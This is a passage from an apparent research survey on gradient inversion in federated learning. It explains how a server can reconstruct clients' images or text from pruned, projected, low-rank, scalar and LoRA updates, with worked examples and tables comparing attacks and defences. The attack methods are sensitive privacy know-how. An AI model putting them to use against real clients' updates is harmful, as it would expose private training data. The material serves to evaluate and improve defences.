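2. The server multiplies each gⱼ by a cubic polynomial in wⱼ and adds up the results. By Stein's lemma, an identity for normal random variables, the sum approximates a three-way table T = Σᵢ λᵢ xᵢ⊗xᵢ⊗xᵢ. Each entry of T combines products of three values from the same example.
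3. The server splits T into B components. If the examples are linearly independent, there is only one way to do this, and the components are the examples.

Wang and colleagues scale the examples to length 1. The theorem requires the examples to be linearly independent and the batch size to be at most about n^(1/4). For CIFAR images n^(1/4) is roughly 7, though the exact limit depends on constants and logarithmic factors that the theorem does not specify. The width h must be at least on the order of n/π⁴, where π is the smallest singular value of the matrix whose columns are the examples. This value is close to zero when one example is nearly a linear combination of the others. Under these conditions, the typical reconstruction error is at most on the order of √(n/h)/π².

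This method needs only the h gradient entries for the output weights, out of h(n + 1) in total, or 0.03% for CIFAR images. A client could therefore discard nearly all of its gradient and still expose its data, if it kept these entries and the network were wide enough. The result is consistent with the count, because h must be large compared with n.

Few real clients meet these conditions. The network must have random weights and a particular choice of output weights, and for CIFAR it would need far more than 3,072 hidden units. For deeper networks, Wang and colleagues either let a malicious server choose the weights or assume random layers that the attacker can invert. Their main experiments used 5,000 hidden units and a batch of two artificial examples.

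Jeon and colleagues conjectured that a gradient is not enough to determine the data without prior knowledge. Wang and colleagues disagree, and suggest that earlier attacks failed more often because the search was too hard than because information was missing. They point out that finding data that match a gradient is NP-complete in general, even for one example, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. A client may therefore send enough numbers to determine its data even though no attacker can recover that data.

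### Enough numbers, but no reconstruction

The transmitted numbers give an attacker equations for the data, but additional equations help only if they are independent. Suppose Wang and colleagues' network takes CIFAR images as input and has a linear hidden layer with 5,000 units. The gradient has more than 15 million entries, but all of them follow from a single weighted sum of the images, Σᵢ rᵢxᵢ. No attacker can separate even two images from that sum alone. With a quadratic activation, the server learns the space the images span but not the individual images.

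Independent equations can also be almost useless if they are poorly conditioned, meaning that small errors in the numbers cause large errors in the solution. Suppose an attacker wants to recover two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and receives the equations x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁ + 1.01x₂ = 1.004. Solving them exactly gives the correct pixels, but if 1.004 is rounded to 1.00, the solution becomes x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The rounding error of 0.004 changes each pixel by 0.4.

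The factor π in Wang and colleagues' bound describes a similar problem for whole images. For two images of length 1, π² falls from 1 when they are at right angles to 0.02 when the cosine of the angle between them is 0.98. The error bound is then 50 times as large and the required width 2,500 times as large. Two similar photographs in one batch are therefore much harder to separate than one would expect from counting the transmitted numbers.

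Poor conditioning also slows a search, because some changes to the dummy images barely affect the distance. This may partly explain why the original attack reached only about 10 dB on an untrained 20-layer ResNet, even with the complete gradient of a single CIFAR image.

### Too few numbers, but a recognisable image

The count treats every pixel as a separate unknown, although real data have far fewer degrees of freedom. A generator with a 100-number latent code describes four images with 400 unknowns, fewer than the 1,120 numbers a client sends when it keeps 0.01% of a ResNet-18 gradient. The server can then determine the best-fitting images that the generator can produce, but these may not be close to the client's.

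In text, each unknown is a token from a finite vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, so specifying one token takes about 15 bits and specifying a 16-token passage takes about 240, which could fit in eight 32-bit numbers. Zhang and colleagues note that their theorem does not by itself apply to a finite vocabulary, because the nearby inputs that fit the same update may not correspond to any words.

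The gradient itself can also narrow the search. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) uses the weighted averages of the inputs that the server gets when it divides a fully connected layer's gradients for a batch. The weights sum to 1, so the averages lie in the flat space that passes through the inputs. In the earlier example with two images, the divisions gave (1.2, −0.2, −0.5) and (0.25, 0.75, 0.45), which are both on the line through the true images, (0.2, 0.8, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4, 0.1). The attacker can search for two positions on this line instead of six pixel values.

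In general, this reduces the unknowns from B·n to B·(B − 1), or from 24,576 to 56 for eight CIFAR images. Bouros and Liavas added the constraint to Geiping and colleagues' attack and got substantially better reconstructions in some settings. But the server still needs at least as many numbers as there were original unknowns, because finding the flat space requires at least B complete rows of the weight gradient with their biases, which is 24,584 numbers in this case. Top-k also leaves gaps in the rows, so the method does not apply directly to pruned gradients.

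A server that sees the same client repeatedly can combine rounds. It looks for one set of data that explains all the updates:

minimise over x̂:  Σₜ D( uₜ, Cₜ(g(x̂; wₜ)) )

where uₜ, wₜ and Cₜ are the update, the model and the compression step in round t. *FEDLAD* (2024), a framework for evaluating leakage attacks and defences, describes an attack that adds up gradient distances in this way. It reportedly worked better with more rounds, but each one adds to the computing cost.

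A client with 500 CIFAR images has 1,536,000 pixel values. If it sends 11,200 numbers per round, then after 138 rounds it has sent more numbers than it has pixel values. How much those numbers reveal depends on how much the rounds differ. If the model has barely changed, plain top-k may send nearly the same entries again, whereas error feedback sends entries that were left out earlier, and random projection with a new seed sends new combinations of the entries.

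### Random projection with a shared seed

Rostami and Kia base their privacy argument for random projection on the server being unable to tell which gradient the client had. But the server only needs a batch whose gradient gives the right sums, and because it knows the seed, it can calculate the sums for any guess:

D = Σⱼ (uⱼ·ĝ − sⱼ)²

where uⱼ are the random vectors, sⱼ the client's sums and ĝ the dummy gradient.

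The fully connected layer from the earlier sections shows the difference. Its input is (0.2, 0.8, 0.5), its output errors are (−0.3, 0.7), and its gradient has eight entries. Suppose the client sends three sums of these entries with random signs, and they come to 1, 0.78 and 0. If the attacker knows the output errors, it can subtract the bias gradients and is left with

0.4x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.4x₃ = 0.6
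0.4x₁ + x₂ − x₃ = 0.38
x₁ − x₂ + 0.4x₃ = −0.4

The only solution is (0.2, 0.8, 0.5). Infinitely many lists of eight numbers would give the same three sums, but only one of them is a gradient that this layer could have produced with those output errors. With two sums instead of three, every input on a line would fit. Whether the transmitted numbers determine the data therefore depends on how m compares with B·n, not on p.

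Projection also roughly preserves distances between gradients, so an attacker can tell whether a guess is getting closer. Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning*, rely on this for another purpose, which is to detect malicious clients by comparing short versions of their updates. They use a result related to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. For K gradients and

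m ≥ (18/ε²) · (K + 2 ln(2/δ))

random sums preserve the squared length of every combination of those gradients to within a factor of 1 ± ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. With K = 10, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, about 1,480 sums are enough, however large the model is. A server could use them to compare a client's gradient with those of nine candidate images.

This guarantee applies to gradients that are independent of the random vectors, but a search keeps producing new dummy gradients in response to those vectors. Close to the true batch, small changes in the data move the gradient within a space of at most B·n dimensions, and the formula can cover that entire space. For one CIFAR image, setting K = 3,072 in the formula gives about 222,000 sums, or 2% of the ResNet-18 gradient. Fewer sums might work, perhaps as few as 3,072 judging by the count alone, but near that limit the equations are likely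 to be poorly conditioned.

Researchers have made similar privacy arguments for sketches, which add each gradient entry, with a random sign, to one of a small number of buckets. In *FedSKETCH*, Haddadpour, Karimi and colleagues (2020) reason that the server cannot access the gradients themselves. *Enhancing the Privacy of Federated Learning with Sketching* (2019) states part of its case as conjectures to be proved later. A sketch is a linear function of the gradient, so a server that knows how the client assigned entries to buckets can sketch its dummy gradients the same way.

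By contrast, *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) relies on secret sharing rather than projection for secrecy. It splits each update between two servers, which generate the same projection matrix from a shared seed.

Rostami and Kia's evaluation appears to be the only published test of random projection against gradient inversion. It uses Deep Leakage from Gradients, which in its standard form compares complete gradients, so the attack would probably fail against a decoded projection for the same reason it fails against a pruned gradient. A convincing test would have to project the attack's dummy gradients too.

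### Updates of a few scalars

Some clients send even less. In zeroth-order training, they estimate the gradient from values of the loss alone. Li, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Dimension-Free Communication in Federated Learning via Zeroth-Order Optimization*, propose a method called DeComFL. The server sends a seed that generates a random direction z. The client moves its weights a small distance μ in that direction, and reports how much the loss changes:

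s = ( ℓ(w + μz) − ℓ(w) ) / μ ≈ z·g

In the model wx + c with w = 1 and c = 0, the loss at x = 2 and y = 1 is 0.5. Adding μz to the parameters, with z = (1, −1) and μ = 0.01, changes the weight to 1.01 and the bias to −0.01, which raises the loss to 0.51005. The client sends the increase divided by μ, which is 1.005. The exact projection of the gradient g onto z is z·g = 2 − 1 = 1. A scalar update is thus almost the same as a random projection, and an attacker can use the same objective for both.

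Li and colleagues used DeComFL to fine-tune OPT-1.3B, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Each client exchanged 0.24 MB with the server over the whole of training, compared with 1.27 TB with FedAvg. Accuracy was 90.8% with DeComFL and 90.4% with FedAvg, though DeComFL did worse on the five other tasks.

In these tests, a client sent ten scalars for each local step. With one step per round, it would have to take part in at least 308 rounds, using the same image each time, to send as many numbers as one CIFAR image contains. Two of the eight clients took part in each round, so this would take about 1,230 rounds of training, which is feasible because training ran for up to thousands of rounds. But with a fixed batch of 32 images, the client would have to take part in 9,831 rounds, and if it drew its batches from 500 images, 153,600. The count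 therefore suggests that images are substantially protected against an attacker without a strong prior.

An update of only ten numbers can contain enough information to identify a short text. Ten 32-bit numbers hold 320 bits, more than the roughly 240 bits in a passage of 16 tokens. A server with a list of candidate passages could compute the ten numbers for each one and compare them with the client's. Rounding errors in the loss and other texts in the batch would make this harder.

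Taking several local steps also hides less in DeComFL than in FedAvg, where the server receives only the total change. A DeComFL client sends the scalars for every step. Because the server knows the directions and the step size, it can reconstruct each intermediate model and match the scalars one step at a time.

*BAFFLE* (Feng, Pang and colleagues, 2023) uses many more scalars, from 100 to 5,000 per round. At the upper end, the server receives more numbers in a single round than a CIFAR image contains. *BAFFLE* protects these numbers with secure aggregation. Many of its experiments also use a version in which the client trains for a whole epoch and then uploads a full-sized update, which gives up the advantage of sending few numbers.

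Feng and colleagues tested for leakage by comparing the loss differences produced by real data with those produced by random noise, and found the two hard to distinguish. This is weak evidence of privacy, because the test looked at the values alone, whereas an attacker would use the seed to match each value with its direction. They concede that adaptive attacks are possible. *Communication Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Based on Evolution Strategies* (Lan, 2023) has a similar gap. It claims that a third party cannot estimate the gradients without the seed, but an honest-but-curious server has the seed.

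*On the Inherent Privacy of Zeroth Order Projected Gradient Descent* (Gupta, Razaviyayn and Sharan, 2025) proves that random directions alone do not provide differential privacy, a formal limit on how much one record can affect what an observer sees. The proof uses a loss that is zero for every model when all the records are zero, so the client's gradient estimate is also zero. If one record is non-zero, the estimate is non-zero with probability 1, so the server can tell the two datasets apart. The proof also covers exact gradients projected onto a normally distributed random direction.

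This is a worst case for detecting a record, not for reconstructing it. Gupta and colleagues also cite a more favourable experiment by Tang and colleagues (2024), who tried to infer which examples a model had trained on. Zeroth-order training without added noise resisted these attempts about as well as ordinary training with a weak differential privacy guarantee (ε = 10). No gradient inversion attack on scalar updates appears to have been published, so their resistance to reconstruction remains untested.

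## 2024 to 2025: compression measured against stronger attacks and other defences

When a single attack on a compressed update fails, the failure does not show whether the update leaves the data undetermined or the attacker's search just did not find them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses*, therefore ran four attacks against each defence and scored it by the most successful one. They compared defences at settings that harmed training equally, because a client can stop any attack by making its gradient useless for training. Pruning was the best defence they tested on this measure.

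### Error bounds for noise, dropout and pruning

Liu and colleagues first derived bounds on the reconstruction error for the kind of network that Wang and colleagues had studied, with one hidden layer of h units and random weights. A particular attack achieves an error no higher than the upper bound, and no attack can achieve an error below the lower bound.

The upper bounds come from Wang and colleagues' attack. For the lower bounds, the server sees the gradient with Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ. The more strongly the gradient responds to changes in the data, the less this noise matters. By the Cramér–Rao inequality, a standard result in statistics, the error for one example satisfies

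error² ≥ τ²n² / ‖J‖²

where J is the Jacobian of the gradient with respect to the data and ‖J‖² is the sum of its squared entries.

For example, in the model wx + c from the earlier sections, the gradient is (2, 1) when w = 1, c = 0, x = 2 and the known label is 1. The two entries increase with x at rates of 3 and 1, so ‖J‖² is 10. With noise of 0.1, the lower bound on the error is 0.1/√10, or 0.032. Pruning the smaller entry raises this bound only to 0.1/3, or 0.033, while random dropout that removes the larger entry raises it to 0.1.

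For the network with one hidden layer, the bounds have the following orders of magnitude:

| What the client does | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the full gradient | B√(n/h) | τ√(n/h) |
| Adds noise of strength τ₀ | (B + τ₀)√(n/h) | τ√(n/h) |
| Keeps a random share κ | B√(n/(κh)) | τ√(n/(κh)) |
| Prunes the smallest entries | Unknown | τ√(n/(κ̂h)) |

Here κ̂ is the share of ‖J‖² that belongs to the entries the client keeps, 0.9 in the small example. Under random dropout, keeping a quarter of the gradient doubles both bounds. Pruning half the gradient may hardly change the lower bound if the removed entries respond only weakly to the data.

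The upper bound for pruning is missing because Wang and colleagues' attack relies on Stein's lemma, which requires normally distributed hidden weights. Random dropout removes units regardless of their weights, so the remaining weights still have that distribution. Pruning selects entries by size, which depends on the weights, so the proof no longer holds. The missing bound shows only that the proof for this one attack does not apply to pruning, though Liu and colleagues take it as a sign that pruning protects better.

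Pruning may not stop that attack, which needs only the gradient entries for the output weights. In this network, those entries are much larger than the others. Liu and colleagues point out that pruning therefore removes the hidden-weight entries first, and that the lower bound barely changes until the client has pruned n/(n + 1) of the gradient, which is 99.97% for CIFAR images. A client that keeps 0.1% of the gradient would still send nearly everything the attack uses.

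All the lower bounds are also proportional to τ, so they are zero for a client that prunes without adding noise. This form of the Cramér–Rao inequality applies only to unbiased estimates, and an attacker with a prior makes biased ones. The evidence for pruning as a defence therefore comes from the experiments.

### Pruning and noise at equal training loss

Liu and colleagues used 50 CIFAR-10 images to test four attacks on a ResNet-18 that had trained for one epoch. One was Geiping and colleagues' attack, with exact batch-normalisation statistics. Another, the Cocktail Party Attack, treats the gradient of a fully connected layer as a mixture of inputs and separates them statistically. In a third, Robbing the Fed, a malicious server modifies the model so that it leaks its inputs.

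The fourth attack, their own, requires an extra fully connected layer of 16,384 units near the end of the network, most of them with random weights. The server recovers the features entering this layer with Wang and colleagues' method, then searches for images that fit both the gradient and the features. It generates the images with an untrained convolutional network, which favours natural-looking ones. Without any defence, this attack reached an LPIPS of 0.14 on batches of 16, compared with 0.17 for Jeon and colleagues' attack and 0.41 for Geiping and colleagues'.

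Of the four attacks, only Geiping and colleagues' leaves the model unchanged. The other three alter it, which an honest-but-curious server would not do. For the new attack, the researchers also matched the recovered features to images by comparing those features with the true ones, which a real attacker would not have.

The table shows results for batches of two images. Without a defence, the new attack had an RMSE of 0.15.

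| What the client does | Lowest RMSE of the four attacks | RMSE of Geiping and colleagues' attack | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops 90% at random | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.86 |
| Adds noise of 0.001 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Adds noise of 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| Adds noise of 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 1.89 |
| Keeps the largest 70% | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| Keeps the largest 30% | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
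| Keeps the largest 10% | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| Keeps the largest 1% | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1.02 |

Keeping 1% of the gradient protected the images as well as the strongest noise did, with a much lower training loss. At a training loss of about 0.77, keeping 10% of the gradient gave a reconstruction error of 0.26, and adding noise gave 0.22. The gap was wider for batches of eight at a loss of 0.34, with errors of 0.29 for compression and 0.16 for noise, but the 0.16 came from the Robbing the Fed attack.

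The ranking of the defences depends on which attacks the server can use. Against Geiping and colleagues' attack alone, adding noise of 0.01 protected images better than keeping 10% of the update, with a reconstruction error of 0.32 compared with 0.28. Liu and colleagues would say that noise only defeats this attack's search, since other attacks recovered the images. But those attacks needed a modified model, and it is unclear how well a server could recover the images without one.

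The result for random dropout suggests that pruning, too, works partly by misleading the attack's search rather than by removing the information needed to reconstruct the image. With a random tenth of the gradient, the attack reached an error of 0.18, close to the 0.15 without a defence. A randomly thinned gradient is, on average, a scaled copy of the complete one, so an attack that doesn't correct for the missing entries still searches for roughly the right image, whereas top-k leads it to the wrong one. Liu and colleagues describe no change to their gradient comparison that would correct for this.

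Liu and colleagues' own attack also lost its main advantage when clients pruned their gradients. When clients kept 30% of the gradient, the error in the recovered features rose from 0.17 to 0.44 for batches of two. When they kept 1%, the attack did no better than Geiping and colleagues' 2020 attack. The four attacks compared did not include any that use trained image generators, which had previously worked on pruned gradients.

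The numbers are also less precise than they look. Final training loss is only a rough substitute for accuracy, and it was lower with 50% of the gradient kept (0.43) than with 70% (0.59), so small differences may be due to chance. For undefended batches of eight, the average RMSE is 0.15 and the average PSNR is 23.4 dB, but an RMSE of 0.15 corresponds to a PSNR of 16.5 dB. The errors are therefore more useful for ranking defences than for measuring pixel differences.

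### PowerSGD and top-k at the same size

In *Trustworthiness of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Distributed Learning*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared pruning with low-rank compression, another way to send less. They attacked clients training a ResNet-18 with either PowerSGD at several ranks or top-k at the same compression ratios. The table shows the average SSIM. The percentages are estimates based on the layer sizes of a standard ResNet-18.

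| Compression | Numbers sent | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| PowerSGD, rank 50 | 16% | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Top-k, same ratio | 16% | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| PowerSGD, rank 4 | 1.3% | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Top-k, same ratio | 1.3% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| PowerSGD, rank 1 | 0.3% | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Top-k, same ratio | 0.3% | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

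On MNIST, PowerSGD leaked far more than top-k at the same size. On the other two datasets both scored low, though top-k leaked slightly more than PowerSGD on CIFAR-100 at the mildest setting. Each average comes from only ten images, and the scores varied widely between images. Li and colleagues did not report how the compression affected accuracy.

They used the cosine attack of Geiping and colleagues and compared complete dummy gradients with compressed ones. They argue that the attack cannot converge because the cosine distance no longer reaches zero. That is true of this objective, but the server can choose a different one. In PowerSGD it receives the thin matrices P̂ and Q = MᵀP̂, where M is the layer's gradient, so it can minimise

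D = ‖M̂ᵀP̂ − Q‖²

where M̂ is the dummy gradient. The true image has a distance of zero, at least in a client's first round. Later, error feedback adds leftovers from earlier rounds to M.

For some layers, the server doesn't need to search. With a single example, the weight gradient of a fully connected layer is the output errors times the input, so it has rank 1 and PowerSGD transmits it without loss. In the earlier example, the input is (0.2, 0.8, 0.5) and the output errors are (−0.3, 0.7). If the old Q is (1, 0, 0), then P̂ is (−0.39, 0.92) and the new Q is (0.15, 0.61, 0.38). This is the input multiplied by 0.76, the length of the vector of output errors. The server can calculate that length if the client also sends the bias gradients. A batch of B examples gives a gradient of rank at most B, so PowerSGD with rank 4 can transmit the gradient of four examples exactly.

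Only the last layer of ResNet-18 is fully connected, so the protection that Li and colleagues measured may not extend to networks that begin with fully connected layers.

They also tested membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. Compression barely changed its success in most settings. The three methods they used rely on the finished model's predictions, not on updates, and would therefore miss most of what a server could learn from an update.

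### Compression schemes designed as defences

*Learned Parameter Compression for Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Chen, Abrahamyan and colleagues, 2024) presents a compression method designed from the start to protect data. Each client trains an autoencoder, a pair of small networks made up of an encoder that shortens a list of numbers and a decoder that approximately restores it. Clients send full-sized models for the first 35 rounds. They then send the server their decoders once, and after that only compressed weights, which makes each message 4.1 times smaller. During local training, clients also replace their weights with the restored version after each step, so the model learns to tolerate the compression error.

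On CIFAR-10 with LeNet, this lowered accuracy by 0.32 percentage points when clients had similar data and by 1.50 when they did not. Pruning 90% of the gradient lowered it by more than six points in both cases.

Chen and colleagues tested privacy mainly with the attacks of Zhu and Geiping, which recovered only blurred images. One likely reason is that clients compress the weights rather than the change in them. The server has to subtract the old weights to find the change, and even a small error in the weights can be larger than the change from one step.

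Neither attack used the decoder, although the server has it. An adaptive attacker could compute the weights each guess would produce, find the code whose restored weights are closest to them, and compare that code with the client's. The published tests do not show whether this would work.

Pruning 90% of the gradient protected the images on LeNet in these tests, but not on a network with only fully connected layers. The failure on the fully connected network is expected, since division still works on a pruned gradient.

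Nowak, Bott and colleagues (2024), in *QBI*, designed a form of pruning for exactly this weakness. Because a unit that only one example activates reveals that example, the client counts how many examples activate each unit of a fully connected layer. If the count a is between 1 and 15, it selects the largest entries in the unit's row of the weight gradient, up to a share of

0.01 + 0.94 · (a − 1)²/14²

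and sends a random quarter of them. For a unit with one active example, this is 0.25% of the row, and for a unit with 15 it is about 24%. Units with more active examples keep their whole gradient, because averaging already mixes their inputs.

The method reduced perfect reconstructions to zero, which follows almost directly from its design because a perfect reconstruction needs a complete row. A row for an ImageNet photograph has 150,528 entries, so 0.25% of them still reveal about 376 pixel values exactly if the client sends the bias gradient. Nowak and colleagues made only preliminary tests of how the method affects training.

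### A 2026 test with newer attacks

*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) tested pruning against three older attacks, those of Zhu, Zhao and Geiping, and two newer ones, CI-Net and DGGI. CI-Net generates images with a network that has more parameters than it needs, and DGGI uses a diffusion model, which turns noise into images step by step. The clients trained a ResNet-18 with sigmoid activations, which make inversion easier. The table shows test accuracy and average SSIM on CIFAR-10.

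| Defence | Accuracy | Best of the three older attacks | CI-Net | DGGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Pruning, 10% kept | 89.7% | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| Dual gradient pruning | 89.5% | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Soteria | 89.2% | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Noise of 0.001 | 87.1% | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Noise of 0.004 | 85.1% | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| NODE | 90.3% | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

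Pruning almost completely stopped the older attacks, but CI-Net recovered close copies from the same 10% of the gradient. A generic picture would not score 0.85 against particular photographs, so the pruned gradient must still have contained most of the information about them. Dual gradient pruning, a variant proposed in 2024 specifically as a defence, did hardly better.

Pruning no longer ranks first if each defence is scored by the strongest attack against it, as Liu and colleagues recommend. Soteria had nearly the same accuracy as pruning and limited the strongest attack to 0.41, although Yue and colleagues had already defeated Soteria with an attack adapted to it. Pruning still beat the weaker noise on both accuracy and privacy.

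NODE, Ren and Zhang's own method, adds noise at right angles to the gradient, scaled here so that the cosine between the original and altered gradients is 0.2. It does not make the update smaller. Their theoretical argument for such defences assumes that the attacker looks for an image whose gradient equals the altered one, whereas an adaptive attacker would allow for the noise.

### Why the results conflict

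The tests disagree even at similar shares kept. The table compares some of the settings, including earlier attacks that succeeded.

| Test | Client's model | Comparison adapted to compression | Attacker's prior | Share kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 20-layer ResNet | No | None | 20% | SSIM 0.90 |
| Yue and colleagues | LeNet | No | Small code and enhancement network | 5% | Recognisable |
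| Hoang and Dao | LeNet | Yes | Smoothness and pixel range | 10% | 24.5 dB |
| Wu and colleagues | ResNet-20 | Yes | Inverter trained on public images | 1% | 17.0 dB |
| Liu and colleagues | ResNet-18 with an extra layer | None described | Untrained network and batch statistics | 10% | RMSE 0.26 |
| Li and colleagues | ResNet-18 | No | None | 16% | SSIM 0.03 |
| Ren and Zhang, CI-Net | ResNet-18 with sigmoid | None described | Image-generating network | 10% | SSIM 0.85 |

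The share of the update kept cannot explain the disagreement, because attacks succeeded when 10% or less was kept and failed when 16% was kept. A shortage of numbers doesn't explain it either. Even 1% of a ResNet-18 gradient contains far more numbers than the two images in Liu and colleagues' smallest batches, and PowerSGD at rank 1 still sends roughly 36,000 numbers for a single image.

Yue and colleagues counted recognisable images as leaks even when their SSIM was low, which explains some of the conflict. But Li and colleagues found scores of 0.03 and below for top-k on CIFAR-10, far lower than the 0.37 that Yue and colleagues obtained from gradient signs.

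Adapting the attack matters most when clients prune lightly, as in Hoang and Dao's tests. An adapted version of Li and colleagues' attack might therefore do much better at rank 50, which compresses the updates less, and still fail at rank 1.

The attacker's image search method seems to matter more under heavy compression. Ren and Zhang kept the network, images and pruning the same, and SSIM rose from 0.04 to 0.85 when they changed the attack. Detail from the prior rather than the update, as in HCGLA and FGLA, is a less likely explanation for a score this high.

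The results also depend on the network. Sigmoid activations probably helped CI-Net, and Chen and colleagues found that the same pruning protected one architecture but not another. It is unclear how well CI-Net would work on the ReLU networks that most clients use.

Pruning protected other images better than CIFAR photographs. When 10% of the gradient was kept, CI-Net's SSIM fell from 0.95 to 0.36 on chest X-rays, where accuracy dropped by five percentage points, and from 0.65 to 0.11 on ImageNet. Image size may be one reason. Ren and Zhang trained with batches of 16 images. A CIFAR batch contains about 49,000 values, far fewer than the 1.1 million numbers in a tenth of the gradient, while an ImageNet batch at the usual resolution contains 2.4 million.

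## 2022 to 2026: what LoRA adapter updates reveal

The clients in the last section computed a complete gradient and then compressed it. A client that uses LoRA computes far fewer gradient values, because it freezes the weight matrix W and trains only the correction BA. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix at rank 8, B and A together have 16,000 numbers instead of a million. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) cites earlier observations that sending the server fewer gradients may protect clients. The amount of protection depends on which of the two matrices' gradients the server receives and on how the rank compares with the length of the text or the number of image patches.

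### The gradients of the two matrices

A layer with an adapter computes

y = Wx + B(Ax)

where x is the input, A has r rows and matrix B has r columns. As before, δ is the vector of output errors. Raising the entry Bᵢⱼ by a small amount raises the output yᵢ by (Ax)ⱼ times that amount. Raising Aⱼₖ raises (Ax)ⱼ by xₖ times that amount, which then changes every output through column j of matrix B. The gradients are therefore

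gradient of matrix B = δ (Ax)ᵀ
gradient of A = (Bᵀδ) xᵀ

With ordinary fine-tuning, the client would send δxᵀ.

Take the input x = (2, −1, 3, 0) and rank 2. Let A have the rows (1, 1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1, −1), let matrix B have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 2), and let the output errors be (0.5, −0.5). Then Ax = (1, 2) and Bᵀδ = (0.5, −1), and the client sends these numbers:

| | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
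| Gradient of matrix B | 0.5, 1 | −0.5, −1 |
| Gradient of A | 1, −0.5, 1.5, 0 | −2, 1, −3, 0 |

Both rows of A's gradient are multiples of x, so the server can recover the proportions of the input exactly, without any search, but not its scale, because there is no bias gradient to divide by. The gradient of matrix B doesn't help, since doubling x and halving δ would leave both gradients unchanged. For text, the missing scale hardly matters, because the server has a list of all possible inputs and only needs to find the one that points in the right direction.

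The gradient of matrix B reveals much less about x. Its rows are multiples of Ax, which has only r numbers. The input (1, 0, 2, 0) also gives Ax = (1, 2), so with the same output errors it would produce the same gradient. The server knows A, so, as with a random projection, it receives a few weighted sums and knows the weights. The errors δ also depend on the data, but the server can only use that by searching for an input that would produce them.

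LoRA training usually starts with random numbers in matrix A and zeros in matrix B, so that the correction BA is zero and the model initially behaves as it did before. Because B is zero, Bᵀδ is also zero, and so is A's gradient. A client that sends one gradient in the first round therefore reveals only B's gradient.

This protection lasts for one step. In the example with matrix B at zero and a learning rate of 0.1, the first step gives B the rows (−0.05, −0.1) and (0.05, 0.1). If the client trains on the same input again and the errors are still (0.5, −0.5), A's gradient has the rows (−0.1, 0.05, −0.15, 0) and (−0.2, 0.1, −0.3, 0). Both rows are small but exact multiples of x. Under FedAvg, a client takes several steps before it reports, so even its first update normally includes a change in A.

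### Sending only one of the matrices

Some federated systems have clients send only matrix A or only matrix B, usually because averaging A and B separately does not give the average of the clients' corrections, BA. Suppose the matrices are single numbers, and one client has A = B = 1 while another has A = B = 3. Their corrections are 1 and 9, which average to 5. A server that averages A and B separately gets 2 for each, and so a correction of 4.

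*Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces FFA-LoRA, which solves this by freezing matrix A at its random starting values. Clients train and send only matrix B, which also makes the update smaller. *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) introduces FedSA-LoRA, in which clients train both matrices but send only A and keep their own B.

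Guo, Zeng and colleagues chose A because they found that it learns general knowledge, while B learns client-specific knowledge. For linear regression, they show that the best B for a fixed A depends on the distribution of the client's inputs, whereas the best A for a fixed, invertible B does not. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model, separately on three clients' data. After training, the A matrices were more alike across clients than the B matrices, which differed more when the clients' data differed more.

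The gradients suggest that A is the riskier matrix to send. The regression result might seem to imply the opposite, but it describes where training ends up, while the server receives the steps along the way, and every step in A is built from the client's inputs. Keeping matrix B secret does not hide those inputs, because the rows of A's gradient are multiples of x whatever Bᵀδ is. It would hamper an attack that computes dummy gradients, since the server would no longer have the client's whole model.

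In FFA-LoRA, clients don't send the gradient of A, which is the more revealing one, so the server sees each input only as r weighted sums. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SHE-LoRA*, also consider A more vulnerable because it operates directly on user data, though they did not test the matrices separately. There appears to be no published gradient inversion test of FFA-LoRA or FedSA-LoRA. The closest substitute is an image experiment, described below, in which matrix B starts at zero.

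### Several tokens in one gradient

In a language model, the embedding of each token (a word or piece of a word) is a separate input x to the layer. The client's gradient adds up the contributions of all T tokens in the batch:

gradient of A = Σₜ (Bᵀδₜ) xₜᵀ

Suppose the batch has a second token with embedding (0, 1, 1, 2) and Bᵀδ = (1, 1). The rows of A's gradient become (1, 0.5, 2.5, 2) and (−2, 2, −2, 2), and neither is a multiple of a single embedding any more. Each row is now a weighted sum of the two embeddings, and each embedding is also a weighted sum of the two rows. For example, two thirds of the first row minus two thirds of the second gives (2, −1, 3, 0), the first token's embedding.

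The server doesn't know these weights, but it can test any candidate token by checking whether the token's embedding is in the span of the rows, which is the set of all their weighted sums. For the candidate embedding (1, 1, 0, 1), matching the first two numbers requires weights of 4/3 and 1/6. These weights give 3 as the third number instead of 0, so this token was not in the batch.

The test needs at least as many rows as there are tokens. With three tokens and rank 2, the two rows span only part of the embeddings' span, and the true embeddings usually lie outside that part. The server would then reject the correct tokens.

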